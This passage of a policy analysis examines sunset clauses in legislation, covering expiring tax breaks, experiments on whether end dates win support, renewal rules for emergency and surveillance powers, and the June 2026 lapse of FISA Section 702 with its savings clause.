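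Congress had still not restored the enhanced credits by mid-November 2026. Democrats won both chambers that month, and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has promised an early vote. Phillips (2026), in *Jeffries Promises a Fast ACA Subsidy Vote*, gives the example of a single 64-year-old whose 2027 premium would fall from $19,803 to $5,950 if the credits were restored. But the new Congress does not meet until January 3, and people who want coverage from January 1 must enroll by December 15 (Henderson 2026, *ACA Subsidies Deadline*). President Trump could also veto a renewal (Armour and Seitz 2026, *Democrats' Election Rout Is Poised To Dramatically Reorder Federal Health Policy*). So far the expiry has bound, although the basic credits continue and some states are offsetting part of the increase (KFF 2026, *9 Things to Watch for the 2027 ACA Open Enrollment Period*).

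Legislators' intentions in setting an end date are thus a poor guide to whether the law will end. In 2025 Congress faced two end dates that earlier majorities had set largely for budget reasons. It removed the end date on the tax cuts because the party in power wanted them, and let the enhanced credits expire because that party did not. Legislators who use an end date as a budget device risk having their opponents in power when it arrives.

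### Do legislators profit from repeated expiry?

Fred McChesney, an economist and law professor, argued from the 1980s onward that politicians can profit from threats as well as from favors. They can propose a harmful tax or rule and collect donations from those who want it dropped. Rebecca Kysar, a tax scholar, applied the idea to expiring tax breaks in a 2006 article. A temporary tax break ends unless legislators act, so they don't need to propose anything. Its users have to lobby and donate before each expiry, which they mostly wouldn't have to do if the break were permanent.

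The threat of expiry can raise donations only if renewal is in doubt. Suppose a tax credit is worth $10 billion a year to an industry, and the industry thinks the chance of renewal is 95 percent without lobbying and 99 percent with it. The most it should pay to lobby for a one-year renewal is 4 percent of $10 billion, or $400 million. If it is certain the credit will be renewed even without lobbying, it should pay nothing. Legislators who want donations therefore need a credit that will probably be renewed but might lapse.

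The history of the research credit fits this argument and the budget explanation equally well, since a one-year extension has a low score whether or not anyone donates. The 2017 act is better evidence. Large companies can lobby far more easily than millions of individual taxpayers, so legislators choosing end dates to attract donations would have made the corporate cut temporary. Instead, they made it permanent and the individual cuts temporary, although companies may have lobbied for that permanence. Congress also made the research credit permanent in 2015, giving up its regular leverage over the credit's users, which is hard to explain if donations were the main reason for keeping it temporary.

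Records of lobbying on a renewal cannot settle the matter alone, because companies also lobby on permanent laws and may donate without feeling threatened. A better test would compare spending on lobbying and donations, before and after the research credit became permanent in 2015, between companies that used the credit and similar companies whose tax breaks stayed temporary.

George Yin, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former chief of staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, defends temporary tax laws, arguing that they reveal more of the cost. The score of a permanent law covers only the budget window, and Congress may never vote on the later years. A temporary law gets a new score at each renewal. The table applies this comparison to the $10 billion credit over 20 years.

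| What Congress passes | Score at each vote | Actual cost over 20 years | Total of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-year extension, 20 times | $10 billion | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| A ten-year extension, twice | $100 billion | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| A permanent credit, once | $100 billion | $200 billion | $100 billion |

Yin's arithmetic is right as long as each renewal is scored against existing law, which the Senate did not do in 2025. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, rejects the claim that temporary laws promote fiscal responsibility and argues that they also harm the political process. She attributes the spread of temporary tax laws to budget rules, which favor them because they appear to cost less. Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars*, find her case compelling for taxes but think she extends it too far to other kinds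 of law.

Yin also values the fresh vote that expiry requires. The votes of 2010 and 2013 were real contests, and the second raised taxes on high earners. The votes on extenders were much weaker tests, since members had to accept or reject dozens of tax breaks together. Critics add that an incentive works better if people can rely on it. According to a University of Virginia account, Yin replies that a temporary incentive can work as well or better, and that Congress could make temporary laws fairly predictable if it made this a priority, though it did not do so with the research credit.

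### Whether end dates win support

The bargaining explanation assumes that an end date makes a law easier to pass. Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, tested this on 1,025 randomly chosen bills from the 2007–2009 Congress. About 31 percent contained a time limit, and 13 percent of those became law, compared with 5 percent of the permanent bills.

That gap could overstate or understate the effect of an end date. Urgency may explain part of it, as with the Israeli government bills, but sponsors may also add end dates to bills that are in trouble, which would hide some of the benefit. Fagan and Bilgel therefore looked for something that affected whether a sponsor included an end date but did not otherwise affect the bill's chances, and used the sponsor's number of children. They estimated that an end date raises the chance of passage by 60 percent on average, and by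 about 20 percent for the kind of bill that already has one.

These figures make sense only as proportional increases. Only 13 percent of the bills passed, so an end date cannot have added 20 percentage points to their chances. A proportional increase of 60 percent would raise a bill's chance of passing from 5 percent to 8 percent. The method is also open to doubt, because legislators with more children may differ in age, seniority or party, all of which can affect whether a bill passes. Fagan's own thesis, *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, calls the support from these bills "qualified".

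Underhill and Ayres ran a randomized experiment in the fall of 2019. They recruited 1,639 American adults online and asked each to read one proposed law on either drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The law was liberal, neutral or conservative in content. It had no end date, a five-year term that Congress could renew, or a five-year term that would end unless the federal health department certified that the law had worked. Participants rated their support for the law from 1 to 7.

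Neither kind of end date changed support overall, but the effect on average ratings depended on the politics of the law and of the reader.

| Reader and law | No end date | Five years unless Congress renews | Five years unless certified to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals, conservative law | 2.70 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| Conservatives, liberal law | 3.92 | 3.74 | 3.84 |
| Liberals, liberal law | 5.24 | 4.92 | 5.19 |
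| Conservatives, conservative law | 4.48 | 4.88 | 5.08 |

Liberals became less hostile to conservative laws that had an end date, though their average rating stayed below the midpoint. Conservatives showed no similar change toward liberal laws that had one. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect, in which one side makes a concession that the other does not return. They warn that using sunset clauses more often could gradually make the law more conservative.

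That forecast goes well beyond the data. The experiment had enough participants to detect an effect in the whole sample but not in each political group, and only 60 conservatives read a liberal law without an end date. Underhill and Ayres had expected both sides to respond equally, and they did not correct for the number of tests they ran. Both laws had fairly liberal aims, and the participants were members of the public rather than legislators. The 2017 tax act got no Democratic votes in the Senate despite its end dates.

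Beliefs about Congress are one possible explanation. Among participants who read a law with an end date, conservatives thought it more likely than liberals did that Congress would keep the law even if it failed, with average ratings of 3.60 and 2.93 out of 7. People who doubt that a law will end have little reason to accept its end date as a concession. The history of tax cuts supports that doubt, but the assault weapons ban did expire as written in 2004, because its opponents had the power to block renewal.

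## Choosing who may renew, and by what vote: emergency and surveillance powers

Opponents of the assault weapons ban could block its renewal because of its renewal rule. Such a rule sets who decides, how many votes renewal takes, and whether those voting can amend the law or only accept or reject it. Emergency and surveillance powers are useful for comparing these rules because governments nearly always want to keep the powers, and legislatures have tried several ways of requiring them to seek renewal.

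### Renewal by the holder

The weakest rule lets the holder of a power renew it alone. In 1973 a US Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in effect, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banks in 1933, according to Little at History.com. Congress ended all four in the National Emergencies Act of 1976 and put a one-year limit on every new declaration. But the president can extend an emergency by a year any number of times, just by publishing a notice. The act also does not define an emergency.

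A declaration of national emergency activates powers in other laws. Most declarations rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets the president freeze foreign property and block transactions. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, updated in June 2026, lists 91 declarations.

| Status in June 2026 | Declarations |
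|---|---|
| Continued by the president | 44 |
| Less than a year old | 3 |
| Ended | 34 |
| Apparently never ended or continued | 4 |
| More than a year old, with no continuation noted | 6 |

At least 47 emergencies were therefore in force, and 12 of them had lasted 20 years or more. Presidents revoked 32 of the 34 that ended, in several cases because a newer emergency had taken over the same sanctions. Congress ended one, the Covid-19 emergency, by a resolution that President Biden signed in April 2023, a month before he planned to end it himself. The Brennan Center lists only one that expired under the one-year limit, an order from 2000 protecting Russian property linked to a uranium deal, and by then a newer emergency covered the same property.

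President Carter declared the oldest surviving emergency on November 14, 1979, ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took hostages. His order froze Iranian government property. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but presidents have continued the emergency every year since, and the latest notice on the list dates from November 2025. Presidents have long given the same reason in these notices, that relations with Iran are not back to normal and the two countries are still carrying out the 1981 agreements. The sanctions may be justified, but by now they are ordinary foreign policy. A second Iran emergency, declared in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, and the president then continued it as usual.

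The 1976 act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs majorities in both houses but not the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled out such resolutions in *INS v. Chadha*, holding that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. Congress amended the emergencies act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, calls the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto "effectively insurmountable".

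If every member votes, ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, up from 218 and 51 before *Chadha*. If emergencies lapsed unless Congress renewed them, 218 representatives or 51 senators could end one by voting against renewal.

In 2019, Congress tried to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the southern border to pay for a wall Congress had declined to fund in full. Both houses voted to terminate it, the Senate by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell 38 short of the required two-thirds. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, writes that earlier presidents had seldom declared emergencies outside the sanctions law, and then only for sudden events such as the September 11 attacks. If so, the presidents' own restraint had limited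 these powers, and the one-year term had done little. Presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term between 1981 and January 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review. Trump declared 11 in little more than the first year of his second term.

The president's allies can also keep Congress from voting at all. The act sets deadlines for a vote on a resolution to end an emergency. In March 2025 the House majority passed a rule that stopped the remaining days of that year's session from counting toward the deadlines for the emergencies behind Trump's first tariffs.

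Courts offer some protection, but mostly against particular uses of an emergency. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under IEEPA. He withdrew them, but in March continued the emergency over trade deficits for another year. Diamond notes that judges will decide whether a law grants the power a president claims, but often treat the existence of an emergency as a political question.

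### Renewal by a legislature

Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in November 1974, eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The act let the police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and let ministers bar people from Great Britain. It would lapse after six months unless Parliament approved an order to continue it. Parliament did so, then passed new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989 and held yearly renewal votes. Members could reject the order but not amend it. The Labour opposition voted against renewal for years and lost each time because the government had a majority. In 2000 a Labour government replaced the temporary acts with a permanent one.

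Later British renewals drew even less attention. Since 2011 the Home Secretary has been able to restrict terrorism suspects whom no court has convicted, but the power must be renewed every five years. In October 2016 the House of Commons approved the first renewal without debate, according to PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016).

In a parliamentary system the government usually controls the majority in the main chamber, so requiring a vote there to renew a power leaves the government nearly as free as if it could renew the power itself. Australia's control orders, for example, which let a court restrict a person's movements and contacts without a conviction, were due to end in December 2015. In 2012 the country's independent monitor of security laws recommended repealing them, but Parliament extended them in 2014 and has done so again since.

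In 2003, Australia also gave its domestic intelligence agency powers to question and detain people who might know about terrorism. AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016) predicted that politics would almost certainly decide the next renewal and that the official review would have little influence. Parliament then extended both powers, but in 2020 it repealed the detention power, which the agency had never used, and kept the questioning power.

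The United States separates the holder of the powers from the legislature more fully, and renewals there have been more contested. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the September 11 attacks and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. The Senate vote was 98 to 1. The Department of Justice (2005), which wanted the law renewed, counted 23 hearings with over 60 witnesses before the deadline and more than 30 new safeguards in the renewal bill. The House passed the bill, but its supporters could not get the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate (PBS NewsHour, *Patriot Act Passes House, Stalls in Senate*, 2005).

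The senators who blocked the Patriot Act renewal bill did not want the law to lapse. Charles Schumer rejected a choice between "one particular version or no Patriot Act" and wanted to extend the existing law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Life for Patriot Act Is No Bush Win*. Congress passed two short extensions while negotiations continued. In March 2006 the Senate voted 89 to 10 for a version that added privacy protections, made 14 of the 16 expiring provisions permanent and renewed the other two for four years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Renewal of Patriot Act Passes Senate*. The sunset clause therefore led to some new safeguards, but Congress removed nearly all the expiry dates at the first real opportunity.

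Section 215, which let the FBI obtain business records, was one of the two provisions that stayed temporary. Congress kept renewing it. In May 2011, the Senate voted 72 to 23 to extend it for another four years (emptywheel's *The PATRIOT Act Vote* (2011) lists the opponents). In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was using Section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The section briefly lapsed on June 1, 2015, and the next day Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection.

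Just Security's *Sunsets Need Sunshine* argues that the reform needed both the leak and the end date, since Congress had already renewed Section 215 seven times. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* also credits the end date, because the leaks came two years before the reform and, without a deadline, Congress might have kept arguing and left the program intact. Both accounts are plausible, and they suggest that a legislature gains little from voting on a power if it does not know how the holder is using it.

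Section 215 and two related powers lapsed again on March 15, 2020. The House and Senate passed different renewals, Trump threatened a veto, and Congress never finished the bill. Investigators could still use the powers in cases that had begun before the lapse. Of the 16 original provisions, 14 became permanent after about four years and two lapsed after 18.

Pandemic laws repeated the British pattern. The Coronavirus Act 2020, which Molloy (2020) describes as a wave of temporary measures, had a two-year limit, and the Commons voted every six months on whether its powers should continue. Members had to keep or reject all the remaining temporary powers together, including sick pay and video court hearings as well as police powers to detain people who might be infectious. They voted to continue by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 the following March. Most of the act expired on time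 in March 2022. But the government had imposed England's lockdowns under a permanent 1984 public health law, so rejecting the Coronavirus Act would not have lifted them.

| Power | Who renews | Who can stop a renewal | Can the vote amend it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national emergencies | The president | Two thirds of both houses | No | 44 continued as of June 2026 |
| UK Prevention of Terrorism Acts | Parliament, by order | A majority in either house | No | Permanent law after 26 years |
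| US Patriot Act provisions | Congress, by a new act | A majority in either house, 41 senators, or a president whom Congress cannot override | Yes | 14 permanent, two lapsed |
| UK Coronavirus Act | House of Commons | A majority | No | Mostly expired after two years |
| Canada's anti-terrorism powers | Parliament, by resolution | A majority in either house | No | Lapsed in 2007, restored in 2013 |

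### When a legislature lets a power go

Canada passed its Anti-terrorism Act in December 2001. Its two most disputed powers let the police arrest someone and hold them for up to 72 hours to prevent an attack, and let a judge compel a person to answer questions about terrorism. Both powers were given a five-year end date in exchange for quick passage, according to Canadian Lawyer. When that date arrived in February 2007, Stephen Harper's Conservatives governed with a minority of seats. The House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against their motion to extend the powers, as CBS News' *Canada Scraps 2 Anti-Terrorism Measures* reported.

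The vote had little to do with evidence. *Better Late than Never?* (Roach 2007) describes a "highly partisan and fractious debate" in which a committee's interim report on the two powers had little influence. The act required a full review by the end of 2005, but the committees didn't finish it until March 2007, a month after the powers lapsed. The police had apparently never made a preventive arrest under the act. Prosecutors had sought one compelled hearing, during the trial over the 1985 Air India bombing, and the Supreme Court upheld the procedure by six votes to three. Harper won a majority in 2011, and Parliament restored both powers in 2013 with another five-year limit, so the expiry bound for about six years.

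In 1999 Congress let the independent counsel law lapse because neither party wanted it. Republicans still resented the Iran-Contra investigation, and Democrats had just seen Kenneth Starr's investigation lead to President Clinton's impeachment. Starr himself told a Senate committee that Congress should not renew the law, and the Justice Department was already preparing rules to replace it.

The assault weapons ban had more support. President Bush said in 2004 that he would sign an extension, but House leaders never brought one to a vote. An evaluation for the Justice Department that year suggested renewal would have a small effect on gun violence at best, which made it easier to let the ban expire.

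In all three cases, the people who could block renewal preferred no law to the version proposed. The senators who held up the Patriot Act in 2005 had enough votes to let it lapse but wanted an amended law, so it survived. Each lapse also seemed likely to do little harm, which helped, because the power had a substitute, a doubtful effect or hardly any users. Such low stakes can't be enough by themselves, since Australia repeatedly renewed a detention power that nobody had used.

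The much older Sedition Act of 1798 shows the value of timing an expiry. It criminalized publishing certain criticisms of the government, and the Federalists used it against their Republican opponents. Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* notes that it expired on March 3, 1801, the last day of John Adams's presidency. Adams's party could therefore use the law until his term ended, but a victorious opponent could not then use it against them.

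These cases are a small sample, chosen because the laws lapsed, so they are more useful for showing how a lapse can happen than for predicting when one will.

### What makes people approve and extend a temporary measure

*The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures* (Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments on whether a time limit makes people accept a harsh power and whether past use makes them keep it. The participants were Jewish Israelis, surveyed online between August and November 2016. Each read a proposal to let the security agency use physical force when interrogating Jewish Israelis suspected of terrorism, then approved or rejected it.

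In the first experiment, 1,206 people read versions that differed in how long the policy would last and how long it had already been in force. A time limit made no clear difference to a new policy, which 60.2 percent approved as a temporary measure and 55.0 percent as a permanent one. Past use made a larger difference, with 59.2 percent approving a new policy and 74.8 percent approving the extension of an existing one. This effect is small by statistical convention (φ = 0.14), but the odds of approval roughly doubled, and a difference of 15.6 percentage points would change the outcome of many votes.

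Approval hardly depended on how long the policy had been in force, at 72.8 percent after six months and 75.8 percent after five years. People were also about as willing to make an existing policy permanent (73.0 percent) as to extend it for a limited time (76.7 percent). If legislators behave the same way, the first renewal is as hard to refuse as the fifth, and a shorter first term does not make refusal much easier.

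Motsenok and colleagues attribute the result to status quo bias, a preference for whatever is already in place. Participants may instead have reasoned that a policy that had lasted for years probably worked. The experiment did not tell them how well the policy had worked, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters to a drafter because a good review could correct a mistaken guess about effectiveness but might do little about reluctance to change.

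The second experiment, with 402 people, tested whether opponents of a policy would accept a temporary version as a compromise. One group considered only a six-month policy, and 53.3 percent approved it. The other group first considered the policy without a time limit, which 52.6 percent approved, and then the six-month version. Of those who had rejected the first proposal, 11.2 percent, or about ten people, accepted the second. In the first experiment, 11.3 percent of opponents changed their minds when offered a shorter term.

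But the compromise also lost supporters. Only 43.2 percent of the second group approved the six-month version, so more than a quarter of those who had approved the unlimited policy must have rejected the temporary one. Some may have thought they were choosing between the two. In a legislature, most of those people would probably prefer the temporary law to none, and the ten converts would be a net gain.

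In the third experiment, 395 people saw all the options together. Rejection got 38.7 percent, permanent approval 17.5 percent, and the three temporary terms together 43.8 percent. Most of those who chose a temporary term took the shortest one. A one-year term got 32.5 percent when it was the shortest option, but 12.6 percent when the shortest was six months. Participants seem to have responded more to a term's place on the list than to its length, which gives whoever writes the list considerable influence.

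Motsenok and colleagues conclude that temporary options raise overall support when people can compare a temporary policy with a permanent one and with none. Their third experiment offers some support for this but does not quite establish it, because no group could choose only between a permanent policy and none. All three experiments used ordinary citizens and a single policy in one country. The results fit Underhill and Ayres's finding that adding an end date did not change Americans' overall support for a law.

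### Do end dates make harsh laws easier to pass and keep?

In *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (2013), the law professor Emily Berman argues that sunset clauses in counterterrorism laws do more harm than good because they help to entrench the mistakes they are supposed to fix. Legislators worried about civil liberties insist on an end date and in return help to pass a law they might otherwise have resisted, expecting to correct it after the crisis. But the sense of threat may not have faded by the end date, and the president has an outsized role in counterterrorism policy, so the law stays.

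Case studies by John Finn and John Ip support the second half of this argument. As Motsenok and colleagues summarize them, both found that end dates on counterterrorism powers did not produce more information or debate, and that legislatures often extended the powers without further deliberation. When a power did end, it was usually because of outside political conditions. *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (McGarrity, Gulati and Williams, 2013) notes a related complaint from critics of Australia's laws, that a sunset clause is a "spoonful of sugar" that helps bad legislation go down.

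Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, replies that Berman mistakes correlation for cause. Frightened legislators pass sweeping laws with or without an end date. Congress set no end date for its 2001 authorization of force against those responsible for September 11 or its 2002 authorization of the Iraq war, and both proved very hard to revise. On this view, legislators add a sunset clause because they suspect they are overreacting.

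Lauenroth also points to Section 702, the foreign surveillance law that lapsed in 2026. Before its 2024 renewal, the government declassified an unprecedented number of documents to make its case. Congress then required audits of searches for Americans' communications and ended nearly all FBI searches for evidence of ordinary crimes. It did not require a warrant, the change civil liberties groups had wanted most. This is good evidence that renewals can produce information and reform, though one well-known program may not be typical.

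The wartime authorizations show that overreach can happen without an end date, but an end date may still help a bill pass. The Patriot Act, which got 98 votes in the Senate, would surely have passed in some form without one, but Canada's government added an end date to win support. Canada fits the first half of Berman's argument, that an end date helps a bill pass, but contradicts the second, because the powers did lapse.

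Whether the clause backfires depends on how much it helps the bill pass and how often renewal succeeds. Suppose a permanent bill has a 50 percent chance of passing and would stay in force for at least 20 years. Its expected life over that period is ten years. If a five-year limit raises the chance of passing to 60 percent, and each renewal succeeds with probability *r*, the expected life is 0.6 × 5 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³) years. When *r* is 0.7, that gives 7.6 years, so the clause protects people. When *r* is 0.95, it gives 11.1 years, and Berman is right. The two versions of the bill have the same expected life when *r* is about 0.88.

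Counterterrorism renewals have often succeeded more than 88 percent of the time, as the British acts did for 26 years. But the calculation omits any safeguards added at renewal and assumes the ten-point gain in the bill's chance of passing. If the end date does not help the bill pass, it cannot lengthen the law's expected life. A legislator should therefore refuse to trade a vote for an end date unless the renewal rule gives opponents a realistic chance of defeating renewal.

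### Writing the renewal rule

The official who holds an emergency power should not be able to renew it alone. A president may need to declare an emergency within hours, but Congress can vote within weeks. Several reform bills would end a declaration after 30 days unless both houses approved it, and would require another vote each year.

In a parliamentary system, requiring a legislative vote for renewal is not enough if the government controls the legislature. A drafter can require a larger majority than the governing party is likely to have, so that some of the opposition must agree. Motsenok and colleagues suggest requiring a larger majority for extensions to offset the pull of the status quo. Under South Africa's constitution, a simple majority of the National Assembly can extend a state of emergency once, but every later extension needs 60 percent. The rule offers weaker protection in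 an ordinary statute than in a constitution, since a later parliament can usually amend the statute by a simple majority. Even so, the government would have to pass a new act in public to get around the rule.

A high threshold also makes it easier for a minority to demand concessions in return for renewing a useful power, as the cyber information law shows. It is better suited to detention or secret surveillance, where a wrongful renewal does serious harm, than to a program that most people on both sides want.

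Renewal should normally require a bill that members can amend. Members who object to one part of a law can then fix that part, as Congress did in 2006 and 2015, instead of accepting the whole. But the two chambers may fail to agree, which is how the Patriot Act powers lapsed in 2020. If speed requires a simple yes-or-no vote, members should vote on each power separately, so that they can drop detention without losing sick pay. The clause can allow a single short extension to give negotiators time to finish, but it should require the next renewal to be a full one.

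The expiry date should leave time for a review to reach members before they vote. Canada's review came a month too late, and before 2013 most members of Congress voting on Section 215 did not understand how the NSA was using it. The clause can require the holder of the power to publish, several months before that date, how often it has used the power and how it interprets the law. If the holder misses that deadline, the clause can bar the quick extension procedure, so the government must pass a new act to keep the power.

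## Deciding what stops on the expiry date

The government can keep using a power after opponents defeat its renewal. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act expired on June 12, 2026, after both houses of Congress had failed to extend it, but a clause beside the end date keeps the surveillance it authorized lawful until March 2027.

### The lapse of Section 702

Section 702 let American intelligence agencies collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad by ordering American phone and internet companies to hand them over. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the program's rules once a year, but the agencies chose the targets themselves, nearly 350,000 in 2025.

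The agencies also collect messages from Americans who are in touch with those targets, and the FBI can search those messages without a warrant. Members of both parties have tried for almost two decades to require a warrant, so renewals have been contentious.

| When | What Congress did | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Passed the law | December 31, 2012 |
| December 2012 | Renewed it | December 31, 2017 |
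| January 2018 | Renewed it, after a brief extension | December 31, 2023 |
| December 2023 | Added a short extension to the annual defense bill | April 19, 2024 |
| April 2024 | Renewed it for two years, with changes | April 20, 2026 |
| April 18, 2026 | Extended it | April 30, 2026 |
| April 30, 2026 | Extended it again | June 12, 2026 |

In late 2025 another renewal looked likely. Marquis (2025), in *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization*, suggested that the success of the 2024 changes might persuade Congress to extend the law without amendment. But in April 2026 Republican defections blocked a five-year extension and then an 18-month one, according to Michigan Public's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). Congress then passed two short bills that did little more than change the expiry date. President Trump signed the first, *H.R. 8322* (2026), two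 days before the law would have expired, according to Kim (2026), *Trump Signs FISA Extension Bill Into Law, White House Says*. The second, *S. 4465* (2026), gave negotiators until June 12.

By early June, negotiators were making progress on a three-year extension with moderate reforms and no warrant requirement. Trump then picked Bill Pulte, a housing regulator known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. Even Democrats who usually supported the program refused to renew it while Pulte was Trump's pick, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026).

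A Senate motion to take up an extension failed 47 to 52 (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Fails to Advance Spy Powers Tool Before Leaving DC*, 2026). On June 11, a three-week extension that needed two thirds of the vote failed in the House, 198 to 218, and the Senate failed to pass one the same day (Peller, Pecorin and Hutzler, *House and Senate fail to pass short-term extension of FISA*, 2026). The repeal took effect automatically the next day. It covered all of Title VII, the part of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) that includes Section 702 (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026).

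### How the savings clause keeps the surveillance lawful

Section 403 of the *FISA Amendments Act of 2008* sets the end date, repealing Title VII "except as provided in section 404". Section 404, the savings clause, keeps any order, authorization or directive that the government or the court has already issued in force until its own expiry date. The court approved the program for another year on March 17, 2026, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026).

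Collection can therefore continue for nine months after the repeal. Congress renewed the law for two years in April 2024, but the surveillance will have lasted almost three. The two extensions in April probably did not lengthen that period, because the court gave its approval before the original end date and the savings clause would have protected that approval without them.

Section 404 also preserves what the program needs to work. The court can still enforce directives, and companies that obey them are still protected from lawsuits. The agencies must keep reporting to Congress until the Attorney General certifies that collection has stopped and that the reports are complete. That last provision is worth copying because it keeps oversight in place until the activity ends, even if the law has already expired.

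A savings clause leaves more power in place when the orders it protects are broad. The independent counsel law's clause covered existing cases, and investigators could use the lapsed Patriot Act powers only in cases that had already begun. The court's approval under Section 702 covers a whole program rather than individual targets, so the agencies can presumably keep adding new targets until March. The text is less clear on whether they can send a directive to a company that had none before the repeal.

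People involved disagreed about the risk of a lapse. Axios' *House rejects last-ditch FISA extension ahead of Friday deadline* (2026) warned of immediate legal uncertainty for agencies and companies, and some legislators feared that companies would stop cooperating while challenging the law. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told NPR that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", but that it was irresponsible to accept any avoidable risk. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, expected the court to settle any challenge quickly. The court has 30 days to rule, and a company that disobeys a valid directive faces fines of $250,000 a day or more.

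Both sides had reasons to skew their estimates, because the risk of a lapse affects how members vote. The Brennan Center circulated its analysis before the deadline to rebut claims that the program would "go dark". Members who believed the analysis could vote against renewal without fearing an immediate loss of intelligence. The dispute over Pulte was the more direct cause of the lapse, but a generous savings clause makes any lapse easier to accept and means that much less changes on the expiry date.

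### The Yahoo ruling of 2008

The court had already interpreted a similar savings clause in the Protect America Act of August 2007, the forerunner of Section 702. The act had a term of 180 days, which Congress extended by 15, according to the Congressional Research Service's *P.L. 110-55, the Protect America Act of 2007*. It expired on February 16, 2008. By then Yahoo had refused to obey directives under the act, and the government had asked the court to compel it to comply. Yahoo conceded that the savings clause kept the directives in force, but argued that it did not preserve the court's power to enforce them.

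The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected that argument in April 2008, in *In re Directives to Yahoo!, Inc*. Under a second sentence in the savings clause, the act's "applicable provisions" would continue to govern the surveillance, and the court held that these included the enforcement provision. It saw no reason for Congress to preserve the directives but remove the means of enforcing them. Yahoo's reading would also have freed a company that had never complied while leaving one that had complied still bound.

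Yahoo quoted members of Congress who had stressed during debate that the act was a six-month stopgap. The court gave these speeches no weight because the speakers had not mentioned the exceptions to the end date. Legislators who vote for a law because its sponsors call it temporary should therefore read the exceptions first.

Yahoo appealed, but the court refused to suspend its order during the appeal, and the company began to comply under threat of contempt, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*. The appeals court upheld the order that August. It did not address whether the lapse had ended the lower court's power, so the only precedent on that point is one lower-court ruling. The wording of the 2008 act matters more today, because Congress now lists the court's continuing powers.

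Penalties and liabilities incurred under a temporary federal law can survive its expiry even if it has no savings clause. A general federal statute, which the Yahoo opinion quotes, preserves them unless the temporary law provides otherwise. So prosecutors could in principle have charged someone in 2005 for violating the assault weapons ban in 2003.

### What could replace Section 702 in March 2027

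By early December 2026 Congress had not restored Section 702. Supporters hope to attach it to the annual defense bill before the new Congress meets in January, according to Baratta (2026) in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants to act before then because he expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". Privacy advocates accuse Himes and Senator Mark Warner of defying the midterm voters, as Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. As of November 18, negotiators had not settled whether the defense bill would include Section 702, according to the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

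If Congress does nothing, the court's approval will run out on March 17, 2027, and the agencies will have to rely on other powers. They could ask the court for a separate order for each target, but would have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. They could hardly do this for 350,000 people, many of whom would probably not meet that standard. The president can also authorize some surveillance without a court order for up to a year, mainly of channels that only foreign powers use.

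A week before the lapse, Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged the administration to look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. Such an order probably could not compel American companies to cooperate the way Section 702 did. The expiry would then bind in part, because compelled collection on this scale would end but some of the surveillance would continue under other authority.

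The agencies would also keep the messages they had already collected, because the savings clause does not require them to delete anything. The clause keeps one provision on the use of this information in force indefinitely. But the statutory limits on FBI searches are in Section 702 itself, which the clause preserves only while the court's orders or related lawsuits last. Those limits could therefore end while the agencies still hold the data, unless the court's procedures or the FBI's own policy keep them in place. FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, a period when Congress wrote the bureau's approval rules into law, so losing those rules could matter.

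### Programs that outlive their spending authorization

An end date may also apply to something other than the activity, such as the authorization of its funding. Congress normally funds a program through two kinds of law. An authorization act creates the program and often states how much Congress may provide for each of the next few years. An appropriations act provides the money. When the years in the authorization run out, the program's powers and duties usually remain in force, and Congress can keep appropriating money for it.

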